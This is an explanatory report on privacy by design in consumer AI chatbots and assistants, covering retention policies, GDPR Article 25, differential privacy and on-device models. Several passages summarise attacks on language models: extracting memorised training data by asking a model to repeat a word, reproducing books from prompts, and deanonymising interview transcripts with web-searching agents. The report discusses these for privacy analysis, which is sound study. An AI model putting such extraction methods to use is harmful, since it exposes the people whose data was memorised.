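# Privacy by design in consumer AI products, and whether companies adopt it voluntarily

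## What privacy by design means in a consumer AI product

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a product's architecture and default settings, instead of adding it later or leaving it to the user. It applies to any system that handles personal data, but it is hard to apply to consumer AI products (the chatbots, phone assistants and personal agents that companies sell or give to individuals) because much of the personal data in them is what people choose to confide. The provider (the company that runs the product) decides how much of this data to keep, who may read it and how else to use it.

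Deloitte surveyed nearly 4,000 US consumers in 2024 and found that 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a Consumer Reports survey published the same year, 45% of Americans thought chatbot companies should never store health information at all. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the legal scholar Christakis (2026) compared such expectations with the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. All five providers reserved the right to let people read conversations, and all five used consumer chats to improve their products unless the user changed a setting or chose a special mode.

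### The path of one message

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they have had headaches and nausea for three weeks, fear something serious and have not told their spouse. ChatGPT is a convenient example because it gets more web traffic than any other chatbot and because OpenAI documents most of the steps in handling such a message. The documents show what OpenAI allows itself to do with a chat, but not what happened to any particular one.

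Until the user presses send, the text is on the phone, where anyone holding the unlocked device can read it. When the user sends it, OpenAI receives the text and, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026), also collects the internet address, the time of the request, device identifiers and a general location. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of service providers, so the hosting companies also hold the message. An intruder who breaks into any of these systems might read it too, and OpenAI acknowledges in the policy that no internet transmission is fully secure.

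Automated safety checks come next. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the tools. A worry about headaches would probably pass. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a message that trips a filter can go to human reviewers, after which the company may close the account or contact the police. In June 2025 an automated system flagged one account, and reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the user but didn't alert police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The user later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, as OpenAI acknowledged in a letter to a Canadian minister. The case shows that people read some chats, and it is also the best argument providers have for keeping that ability.

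Human review, in which a provider's staff or contractors read conversations, is not limited to safety. OpenAI lists four reasons for it on its help page about consumer data: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support and troubleshooting, handling legal matters, and improving the model if the user has not opted out. The company says it logs all such access. Google detaches a Gemini chat from the user's account before review, but someone who knows the family may still recognize the writer from the story of the headaches and the spouse. Christakis found that Google could keep reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, could keep flagged conversations for two years and their safety scores for seven.

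The provider may also train models on the message. Users can opt out, but at least two of the five providers let one thumbs-up or thumbs-down click override that choice for the whole conversation. Models sometimes memorise and reproduce their training data, so future users might conceivably see the text. The chance is small for any one message, though King and Saade (2026) noted in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that unusual data is more prone to this.

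If memory is on, ChatGPT may also save the fact that the user has headaches and draw on it months later. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users on the Free and Go plans may see ads, and if personalisation is on, past chats and memories can help select them. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not the chats. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, but that rule covers only where ads appear, not what information is used to choose ads shown elsewhere.

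After the user deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already detached the text from the account for model improvement or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A subpoena is one such reason, so a court or the police may obtain a conversation that the user believes is gone. If OpenAI were sold or went bankrupt, its successor could receive the data along with the other assets. If the user had sent the message to a connected search or shopping service, that company's terms would apply to its copy.

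### From Cavoukian's principles to Article 25

Ann Cavoukian, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario from 1997 to 2014, gave privacy by design its best-known form. Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, set out seven principles:

1. Prevent privacy harms before they happen.
2. Make privacy the default setting.
3. Embed privacy in the design of the system and the business practice.
4. Keep full functionality, without trading privacy away against other goals.
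5. Secure the data through its whole life, including its destruction.
6. Keep the operation visible and open to independent verification.
7. Put the individual's interests first.

The second principle bears most directly on the symptom message. Cavoukian's test is that "if an individual does nothing, their privacy still remains intact," and a chatbot that trains on conversations until the user objects fails it. The fourth principle is harder to accept as written. A provider that cannot read chats will find it harder to catch a user who is planning violence, and good engineering cannot remove some conflicts of this kind. Cavoukian also asked companies to commit to standards generally higher than the law's, and in a shorter sheet asked for "special vigour" with medical and financial data.

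Privacy commissioners from several countries backed the principles in a joint resolution and encouraged their colleagues to work them into legislation. The US Federal Trade Commission followed in 2012 with a recommendation. The European Union adopted a binding version in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 25 of the GDPR applies to the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data, which for a chatbot is normally the provider.

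The article's first paragraph requires the controller to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation" (replacing names with codes), both when it plans the processing and while it carries it out. The measures must put data-protection principles such as data minimisation into practice "in an effective manner". In choosing them, the controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people. Under the second paragraph, the controller may by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who has access. Default settings also may not make the data accessible to an indefinite number of people. The third paragraph lets a controller use an approved certification as part of its proof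 of compliance.

Article 25 of the GDPR does not require any particular technology. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, confirmed this in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The controller must choose measures that work and be able to demonstrate that they do. Cost may influence the choice between effective measures but does not excuse having none. This flexibility keeps the rule from becoming outdated but leaves engineers unsure what would satisfy it. *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a legal analysis from before the GDPR applied, predicted that flaws in the article would limit its influence on how companies develop systems.

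A second version comes from a treaty outside EU law, the Council of Europe's Convention 108+. Article 10.2 requires controllers to examine the likely impact on people's rights before processing begins, and to design the processing to prevent or minimise interference with those rights. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) apply this to language models and add that an assessment may show that a company should not start the processing.

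### What security and consent leave out

Security keeps out people who don't have permission. It is one of Cavoukian's seven principles, and the GDPR covers it separately in Article 32. But a contractor who opens the symptom message under a provider's rules has not breached security, and neither has the advertising system that uses a memory. Privacy by design starts earlier, with deciding whether the contractor needs access and whether the memory should exist.

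Notice and consent is a different approach, in which the company discloses its practices and the user accepts them or goes elsewhere. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see, and OpenAI gives similar advice on its help page. Christakis called Google's warning a benchmark for candour but said it does not shift responsibility to the user. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT had taken the same position on responsibility in 2024. In a UK study that Christakis cites, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, which makes their consent a weak safeguard even where it is legally valid.

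### Promises and constraints

Most of the protections along the message's path depend on the provider keeping its word. Christakis calls these promise-based in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. OpenAI's four reasons for human access are an example. OpenAI's access controls and logs may well restrain an individual employee, but the company runs them itself and could add a fifth reason by editing a page.

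Constraint-based protection relies on a technical barrier that the provider would have to break or replace. Christakis's leading example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute. When an Apple device needs a server for an AI request, it sends the data to machines designed to use it only for that request, retain nothing afterwards and give Apple's staff no access. This differs from a written policy only in degree, since Apple built the barrier and could replace it. But Apple would have to change the system itself, not just reword a policy, and outsiders, who can inspect the software, would have a chance of noticing.

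### Why safeguards come in layers

No safeguard works every time, so designers combine several. Suppose a deletion system misses one chat in 100 and an access control, for unrelated reasons, lets the wrong employee through in one case in 100. The probability that both fail and expose a chat is then 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the second factor is the chance that the second layer fails *given that the first has failed*. If half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, that factor rises from 1/100 to about 1/2, even though each layer fails no more often than before. The two layers then fail together about once in 200 cases, fifty times as often as if their failures were independent.

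A change of company policy is the most worrying of the causes that can weaken several privacy safeguards at once. In September 2025 Anthropic, until then the exception among the large providers, began using consumer chats for training by default. For users who allowed training, the retention period rose from 30 days to five years, although deleting a conversation still overrode it. One decision thus loosened two nominally separate safeguards, the limit on reuse and the limit on storage. An administrator who controls both the access list and the access log creates the same weakness on a smaller scale. Two promises from one company therefore protect users less than one promise combined with a barrier that the company cannot quietly remove.

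Christakis proposes a layered product of this sort, a "Sealed Mode" for health conversations that would combine a ban on training and advertising with short retention, rare and auditable human access, and encryption. The obvious objection is that people would use it to hide abuse. Christakis would restrict the mode to health topics and keep narrow automated checks, escalating only severe cases to human reviewers. These safeguards answer part of the objection, but they also mean the mode would not be completely private.

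### Three conditions of adoption

These safeguards cost money, and some of them leave the provider without data it would like to have. King and Saade argue that without regulatory rules the public largely depends on developers to protect privacy voluntarily. How safe that is depends on what companies do when nobody makes them act, so it matters whether a company was required to adopt a safeguard. Public records allow a rough classification on this basis.

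| Condition | Observable test at the time of adoption |
|---|---|
| Required by law | A law in force covers the product and its users, and demands the safeguard or a result the provider could not reach without it |
| Under public or legal pressure | No such law applies, but there is an open investigation, a pending lawsuit, a live bill or recent press exposure concerning the same practice |
| Unforced | A search finds none of these in the provider's main markets |

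The second row is limited to "the same practice" because large providers nearly always face some lawsuit. If every lawsuit counted, almost none of their safeguards would qualify as unforced. The third row may wrongly count a safeguard as unforced, because it relies on the absence of public evidence of pressure, and a regulator may have sent the company a private letter.

Real cases tend to fit more than one row. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland while it tested them in the United States. European law is the most obvious explanation, but OpenAI gives no reason on its help page, and a cautious rollout would look the same from outside. A provider may also build a feature because one region requires it and then ship it worldwide, so the same feature is compulsory in some places but voluntary elsewhere. Companies also act ahead of laws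 they expect. Because Article 25 doesn't prescribe a technique, a provider that picks an unusually strong one is partly obeying the law and partly going beyond it.

All three rows involve commercial motives. Cavoukian named a sustainable competitive advantage as one of the aims of privacy by design, and the EDPB encourages companies to market their compliance even though the law requires it. A company can also adopt a safeguard voluntarily because it helps sell phones.

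## Collecting less and keeping it for less time

Data minimisation means collecting, using and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. For a chatbot, this involves five decisions: what the app sends to the provider's servers, what the servers log, whether the logs are linked to the user's account, whether the text is used for training, and when the provider deletes it. A company can be strict about one of these and lax about the rest.

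A phone assistant can send much more than the user's question. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the Gemini mobile apps collect contacts, call and message logs, installed apps and screen content, subject to system permissions. A design that collected less would search the contacts on the phone and send only the one it needs. According to the notice, the apps may also activate by accident when a noise resembles "Hey Google", and if Gemini responds, Google treats the recording as a normal request. Google also collects the model's thinking steps, which could restate a user's problem more plainly than the user did.

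Saving chats and allowing training on them are separate decisions, but Gemini long combined them in one switch called Keep Activity. Anyone who wanted to reread old chats had to let Google train on them. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that Google announced separate settings for the two in November 2026. The link was not technically necessary, because a searchable history and a training set serve different purposes. In the August version of its notice, Google also said that it processes chats into anonymised data to improve its services, a use that no Gemini setting controls. How much that matters depends on how anonymous the data is.

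### What a temporary chat still stores

A temporary chat (some companies call it incognito) changes only some of the five decisions. The message still goes to the provider's server, because the model runs there. The app leaves the conversation out of the visible history, and the provider doesn't train on it. But the provider keeps a copy for a fixed period, in case it needs one for safety checks or to recover from a fault.

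Under the August notice, Google kept that copy with the user's account for 72 hours, even though the temporary chat did not stay in the user's history list. Google used the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its answers and could still use human reviewers to protect users and the public.

InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, described OpenAI's change to ChatGPT's temporary chats. These chats ignore saved memories by default, but users can now choose, before the first message, to let a chat read them. The chat creates no new memories while it stays temporary. If the user later saves it to the permanent history, the ordinary rules apply, and it may be used for training.

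Sending feedback can undo much of the protection a Gemini user gets from turning Keep Activity off. Google collects the feedback together with up to 24 hours of chats and any files in them. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years, its limit for reviewed chats, even if the feedback was about a single answer.

King and Saade urge developers to keep introducing temporary modes so that people can have sensitive conversations without anyone retaining the transcripts. Users probably expect these modes to work that way, but current products retain the transcripts for weeks.

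### The retention arithmetic

If V conversations arrive each day and the provider keeps each one for R days, the store settles at

S = V × R.

In November 2026, Google extended the retention period for temporary chats, and for chats held with history off, from 72 hours to around two months, according to International Business Times' *Google Extends Gemini Chat Retention To Two Months, Even With History Off* (2026). If users held one million such chats a day, for example, Google would store 3 million conversations under the old period and about 60 million under the new one. At any constant daily volume, a thief who copied the store, or a court that ordered Google to hand it over, would get about 20 times as many conversations as before.

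The factor is smaller when an intruder stays. An intruder who goes unnoticed for T days gets the stored conversations plus those that arrive in the meantime, or V × (R + T). If T is 30 days, that is 33 million conversations under the old rule and 90 million under the new one, only 2.7 times as many. Short retention helps most against a single theft or a one-off demand. A court can also order a provider to stop deleting, in which case the provider must keep data beyond the stated period.

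Exceptions can affect how much data a company stores more than its standard retention period does. Google says its reviewers see a subset of chats, but not how large a subset. Suppose they see 1% of the million daily chats, and Google keeps those for the full three years, or 1,095 days. Under the three-day rule, it would be storing 10.95 million reviewed chats and 2.97 million others, so reviewed chats would make up 79% of the total. The move to 60 days would then multiply the total by about five, not twenty. Anyone judging a retention promise needs to know the size of the exceptions, which providers seldom publish.

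Google's new two-month retention period is about double that of its rivals. Сизов (2026), in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, reported that ChatGPT keeps chats for up to 30 days and Claude for 30 days by default. Google cited safety, feedback and possible system failures, but did not answer a question about what had prompted the change. Gemini keeps chats in the saved history for much longer, 18 months by default, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*.

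### Why removing names does not make a chat anonymous

Software can find and delete most names, email addresses and phone numbers in a conversation. The remaining text may still identify the writer, because a town, an occupation and an unusual illness can together fit only one person. European law therefore treats data as personal if someone could reasonably link it to an individual, even when a code has replaced the name.

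*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), by Tianshi Li, tested whether language models could identify people from published AI conversations. Anthropic had released 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI. Li gave 24 of the scientists' interviews to language models with web search. The models linked six of the interviews to specific scientific works, which revealed the works' authors and in some cases the individual interviewee. The sample is small, and scientists are easy targets because they publish descriptions of their work, while someone asking a chatbot about headaches leaves no such record. Still, the attack required only a widely available model with web search.

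People are easier to identify from their writing when there is more of it. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to match pseudonymous online profiles that belonged to the same person, for example by linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn pages. When tuned so that nine in ten of its proposed matches were right, their method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none. These people had posted in public, often at length, so the figure does not apply directly to a chatbot's logs. But the result suggests that a provider should cut the links between a user's conversations as well as the link to the account, because a year of chats stored under one random code is still a long profile of one person.

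### What a model keeps after the chat is gone

Deleting a chat removes the stored text but doesn't undo any training on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and no single weight corresponds to one conversation. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) explain in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that a model represents words as lists of numbers that reflect the contexts they appear in. The model can therefore associate a person with facts that often occur near their name, even wrongly. In their example, a chatbot associated a German journalist with the crimes from trials the journalist had reported on.

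A model sometimes stores passages of its training data word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped and produced other text, which the researchers compared with a large collection of web pages. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200 in fees. Roughly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

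Later models can also be made to reproduce their training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing the models' safeguards. However, a famous novel appears in training data many times, while a chat about headaches probably appears once, and neither experiment measured how often a model repeats its users' conversations. There is still some reason for caution, because King and Saade note that models are more likely to memorise data used late in training, which is when fine-tuning on users' chats happens.

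Information is hard to remove from a model after training. Researchers have proposed "unlearning" methods that adjust the model to remove the effect of chosen data, but according to King and Saade the only certain way is to retrain it without that data, which is extremely expensive. A provider can instead block certain outputs, but it must then keep a copy of the information it wants to suppress. Opting out therefore protects a conversation much better before a model is trained on it than after.

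Memory features create one more copy of personal data outside the model. Rojas (2026) reported in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, citing OpenAI's help pages, that a memory summary built from a deleted ChatGPT conversation can remain for another 30 days. The Council of Europe warns in its draft guidelines that it may be unclear who has to erase personal data held in parameters, logs and memory systems run by several companies.

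### Learning from users without keeping their words

Providers have legitimate reasons to study conversations. They want to know what people use the product for, where it fails and how people abuse it, and they can learn much of this from totals alone.

*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to show analysts how people use AI without their needing to open the chats. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and description. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for identifying information. Analysts can then see, for example, that many people are asking for help with web development. In one test on synthetic conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew,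 Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio does more to reduce how many conversations people read than how many Anthropic stores, because the conversations must be on the company's servers when the analysis runs. Its protection also depends on a language model detecting private information, which the model can miss. Anthropic measured how well the filters worked but could not give a mathematical guarantee.

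Federated learning trains a model while leaving the raw text on users' devices. The provider sends a copy of the current model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on local data and returns only the changes in the weights, which the server averages into an improved model before starting another round. A keyboard app can learn a new phrase this way without uploading anyone's messages. The returned changes can still reveal something about the text, so some systems add secure aggregation. Phones mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so the server can recover only the total. Phones can train a small keyboard model, but the largest chatbot models are far too big for this.

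Even a total can expose someone. If the provider publishes a count before and after one person joins, the difference reveals that person's answer. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data, deals with this by adding randomness. A procedure M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results R,

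Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

One person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0, the data has no influence and the result is useless. Larger values allow more accurate results but also allow more information about each person to leak.

A survey technique from the 1960s, randomised response, illustrates the definition. Suppose a provider asks whether users have discussed an illness with its chatbot. Each user's phone flips a virtual coin. On heads it sends the user's true answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The phone therefore sends the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes (3/4) as from someone whose true answer is no (1/4), so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

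The provider can still estimate the total. If p is the true share of users with a yes, the expected share of reported yeses is

3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2.

If 40% report "yes", then 0.40 = 0.25 + p/2, so p, the true share of yeses, is 30%. The provider learns much less about any one user. It would put the chance that a user's true answer is yes at 30% before seeing their report, and at about 56% after seeing a "yes".

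The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 users, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone had told the truth. The provider would need roughly 4.6 times as many users to get the same precision. Rare events are the hardest to measure, since the noise can hide a problem that affects one user in 10,000.

Repeated questions also weaken the guarantee, because epsilons add up. Two independent answers to the same question, each with an epsilon of ln 3, allow a factor of 9 instead of 3. A published epsilon is therefore hard to interpret without the number of reports it covers. Apple gives both in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for Google's phone keyboard.

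| Consumer feature | What the company learns | Published guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Health | Which types of health data people edit, without the values | ε = 2, one report a day |
| Apple emoji | Which emoji are popular | ε = 4, one report a day |
| Apple QuickType | New words for the keyboard | ε = 8, two reports a day |
| Google Gboard | Next-word prediction | ρ between 0.2 and 2 for each model |

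Gboard's ρ comes from a related definition, and the standard conversion gives an ε of roughly 4.5 to 16, with a one-in-ten-billion chance (δ) that the bound does not hold. Apple's devices add noise before sending anything, while Google adds it to the combined updates during training, so Gboard's users have to trust Google to do that properly.

Some of these numbers are high. At ε = 8 the permitted factor is almost 3,000, which taken literally is a very weak guarantee. But this is a worst-case limit, and real attackers usually learn less. Apple also strips identifiers from the reports so that it cannot easily combine one person's answers over many days, but users have to trust Apple to do this.

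The table covers keyboards and usage counts, which are much simpler than conversations. Google came closer to a chatbot in 2025 with VaultGemma, an openly released language model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch at ε ≤ 2. Google prompted the model with 50-token passages from its training documents (a token is a word or part of one) and detected no memorised continuations. The model performed roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, so someone whose writing filled many sequences would get weaker protection than ε ≤ 2.

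### What minimisation costs the provider

The most obvious loss from discarding real chats is training data. Those chats show what people ask and where the model fails, and without them a provider has to pay testers, generate artificial conversations or ask users to opt in. King and Saade favour opting in, with personal details filtered out before training. But people with the most sensitive questions are probably the least likely to agree, so the model would have the least data on conversations where mistakes do the most harm.

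Deleting data sooner also limits personalisation. An assistant can't take a user's allergy into account next month if the provider deletes all record of it this week. The provider could keep only the allergy and delete the rest of the conversation, which would reduce the amount of data it holds. But the allergy is likely to be the most sensitive part, and the user may not know that the assistant has kept it.

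The strongest objection to deleting data quickly is that it makes abuse harder to detect. Suppose a safety team investigates any account with three suspicious conversations in 30 days. If the provider deletes everything after three days, a user who spaces the conversations ten days apart never triggers the rule. The provider could delete the text but keep a count of warnings, much as Anthropic keeps safety scores for longer than the flagged conversations they describe. This would restore some of the lost detection while storing far less data. However, reviewers would have no way to check the count, and a user who lost an account would have nothing to cite in an appeal.

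## Running the model on the user's own device

Short retention limits how long a provider keeps a conversation, but the provider still receives it. On-device inference runs the AI model on the user's own phone or computer, so the conversation doesn't need to be sent. If the text never reaches the provider's servers, the provider can't review it, leak it, train on it or hand it over to a court. But this protects only text from tasks the device can handle by itself, and the device still sends out other data.

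### How a phone runs a language model

Suppose a user asks an Android phone to proofread an email to a doctor. The email app passes the text to AICore, a system service that runs Google's small Gemini Nano model for many apps. The software splits the text into tokens, and the phone's processor uses the model's weights to generate the corrected email one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. According to Google's developer page *Gemini Nano*, AICore keeps no record of the input or the result.

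An ordinary model needs all its weights (also called parameters) in the phone's working memory, where they take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Apple has two models that run on the user's device, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. The largest model behind its 2026 Siri reportedly derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* attributes that figure to Bloomberg.

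| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's smaller local model | 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Apple's larger local model | 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| Largest model reported behind Siri | 1.2 trillion | 2,400 GB | 600 GB |

An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory, which the operating system and open apps also need. The 3-billion-parameter model fits comfortably at 4 bits per parameter but barely fits at 16. The largest model would fill the memory of 75 such phones even at 4 bits.

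Apple runs its 20-billion-parameter model on phones by keeping it in flash storage, which is larger than working memory but slower. The phone loads into working memory only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit the request, which take up 0.5 to 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Flash is too slow to swap parameters for every token, so the model selects a set when it processes the prompt and changes it only occasionally while answering.

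Memory speed matters as well as size, because an ordinary model reads nearly all its weights for each token it produces. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists the iPhone 16 Pro's memory speed as 60 GB per second, so a 1.5 GB model can produce at most 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 tokens per second. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take up 6 GB, and the limit would be 10 tokens per second.

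Storing weights at reduced precision, known as quantisation, makes a model smaller and faster. With four bits per weight, only 16 values are possible, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 steps and stores a scale factor for each block of weights. If the steps are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4.

The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight open models and found a loss of about 2.5 percentage points each time the precision was halved. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 54.5% on graduate-level questions at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version still scored slightly higher than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family at 16 bits, which scored 48.5%, and its weights took up 7 GB instead of 8. A developer with a fixed amount of memory is therefore often better off with a larger model and more heavily rounded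 weights. Apple also takes the rounding into account during training, so that the model learns to compensate for it.

### What stays on the device and what goes to a server

Software called a router decides whether each request goes to the local model or a server. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked out how Apple's router behaves by watching the messages between system processes on a Mac. The Mac sent a request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers only if the local models couldn't handle that type of task. It did not tell the user where it had sent a request, and it had no setting for using local models only.

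The table combines those tests with Apple's and Google's own documentation, including Apple's privacy policy of September 2026 and Google's *About Android AICore*.

| Products | On the device | On a server |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, tested on macOS 15.4 | Proofreading, rewriting, automatic email previews, photo clean-up | Summaries on request, lists of key points, suggested email replies |
| Apple, 2026 documents | Ranking notifications, the search index of personal content | Image generation, complex reasoning, the most demanding tasks that use other apps |
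| Google's Android and Gemini | Proofreading, transcription, scam detection, suggested replies, summaries of recordings, translation | Conversations in the Gemini app, part of Magic Cue |

Companies can move a feature from the user's device to the cloud. Apple's image generator ran locally in macOS 15.4, but by September 2026 it was sending the user's description to Private Cloud Compute. Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, began using Google's cloud on Pixel 10 phones after Google announced a protected server system in *Private AI Compute*. Both companies chose servers with special protections, but someone who had picked either feature because it was local would have had to follow the announcements to learn of the change. Apple lets users export a log of requests to Private Cloud Compute, but the log shows requests only after they have been sent.

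Apps from other developers add to the uncertainty. According to Apple's *What’s new in AI & machine learning*, the company's programming tools let an app use either the local model or a cloud model such as Claude or Gemini through one framework. Of two apps with the same "summarise" button, one may process the text on the device while the other sends it to the cloud.

A cautious router sends more requests to the cloud than necessary. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million requests, of which small models on a Mac could answer 80.7% correctly. If a router identified four in five of those and sent everything else to the cloud, about 65% of all requests would stay on the device and 35% would leave, compared with 19% for a perfect router. Users would still get good answers from the cloud, so nothing would alert them that some of those requests could have stayed on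 the device.

### How far local models trail cloud models

Google based the latest version of Gemini Nano on its two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*). Google DeepMind published scores for both models and for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, which is too large for a phone.

| Test | E2B | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
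| Questions in many languages | 60.0% | 69.4% | 85.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 43.4% | 58.6% | 84.3% |
| Retail customer service using software tools | 29.4% | 57.5% | 86.4% |

The gap is widest when the model has to use tools, which a personal agent does constantly. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found a similar gap, with scores of 15, 19 and 39 on its general index. The best cloud models are further ahead than these comparisons show, because they also outperformed the 31B model.

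Local models come much closer to cloud models on everyday conversation than on reasoning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave real ChatGPT prompts to models from 2025 and had another model judge whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. The best local model succeeded on 89.2% of the prompts and the best cloud model on 89.5%. On a set of reasoning questions, the local model was almost 16 points behind. The local models included a 120-billion-parameter model on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter model got 38% of a mixed set of questions right and took 37 seconds per question. The same model on the Mac got 44.5% right and took 3.5 seconds per question.

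Small models do best when developers train them for one job. *Mobile AI Factory*, published in November 2026, describes a system that builds specialised models for particular Android phones. The paper reports that these models beat both Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash on five of ten tasks and matched them on three more. The tasks included spotting spam, correcting grammar and extracting calendar events. The cloud models had only five examples of each task to learn from, which favoured the specialised models, but the results do suggest that a phone can do this sort of work without a server.

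The user who has had headaches for three weeks is in a worse position. A model on their phone can tidy up their email to the doctor, but they probably want the most capable model for the medical question, which is more sensitive. A powerful home computer reduces this trade-off between privacy and capability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that models running on a single top gaming graphics card trailed the best available by 6 to 12 months, and perhaps by more in real use. Few people own such a card, and the best cloud models have kept improving too.

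### What leaves the device anyway

Even with a local model, an assistant sends a search query when it needs current information, such as today's news. A query about a rare illness and a nearby clinic can reveal as much as the conversation that prompted it. Passing a task to another company's app also shares some of the user's data.

For some lookups, Apple uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets a device fetch a database entry without revealing to the server which one. Apple's example is finding a ready-made emoji to match a phrase the user often types. The method requires a database prepared in advance, so it can't replace an open-ended web search.

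An assistant may also send context that the user never typed. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a February 2026 policy that predates the new Siri, a device may send Apple the names and relationships of contacts, the names of installed apps, and labels such as the names of people in photos. It also sends its location if the user allows this. Apple links this data to a random identifier instead of the user's account, but a contact's name and relationship to the user are still personal information.

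*AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) found that some of these transfers were unnecessary. Magid, a researcher at a company that sells AI monitoring tools, asked Siri on a Mac to send a WhatsApp message and intercepted the traffic. Siri sent the message text and the recipient's phone number to Apple's servers, outside Private Cloud Compute. When Magid blocked the connection to those servers, Siri still delivered the message. Apple first said it would work on a fix, then attributed the problem to the way other companies' services used Siri. Magid saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage. Switching a phone to airplane mode is therefore a poor privacy check, because a feature that works offline may still upload data when it has a connection.

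Backups and syncing make further copies. Apple (2026) announced that its Siri app would sync conversation history across a user's devices through iCloud, so a chat that began on a phone also passes through Apple's servers. Apple calls this syncing private. The privacy of any cloud copy depends on who holds the encryption keys. If only the user's devices hold them, the company can't read the text it stores.

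Crash reports are easier to overlook. They may include fragments of memory or log entries, which can contain part of the user's request if the developer hasn't removed it. Usage statistics reveal less about the request. Apple may record the size of a Private Cloud Compute request, the feature involved and the time taken, but not the content. If users opt in to sharing analytics, Apple can also collect trends in what its AI features process, using techniques meant to prevent individuals from being identified.

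### Who else can read what stays

Keeping data on the phone keeps it from the provider, but not from other software or from people who can unlock the phone. An assistant that can search messages, emails and photos may let a partner who knows the passcode find something with one question instead of scrolling through years of messages. Microsoft's Recall, which kept a searchable record of screenshots on the user's PC, drew objections for this reason.

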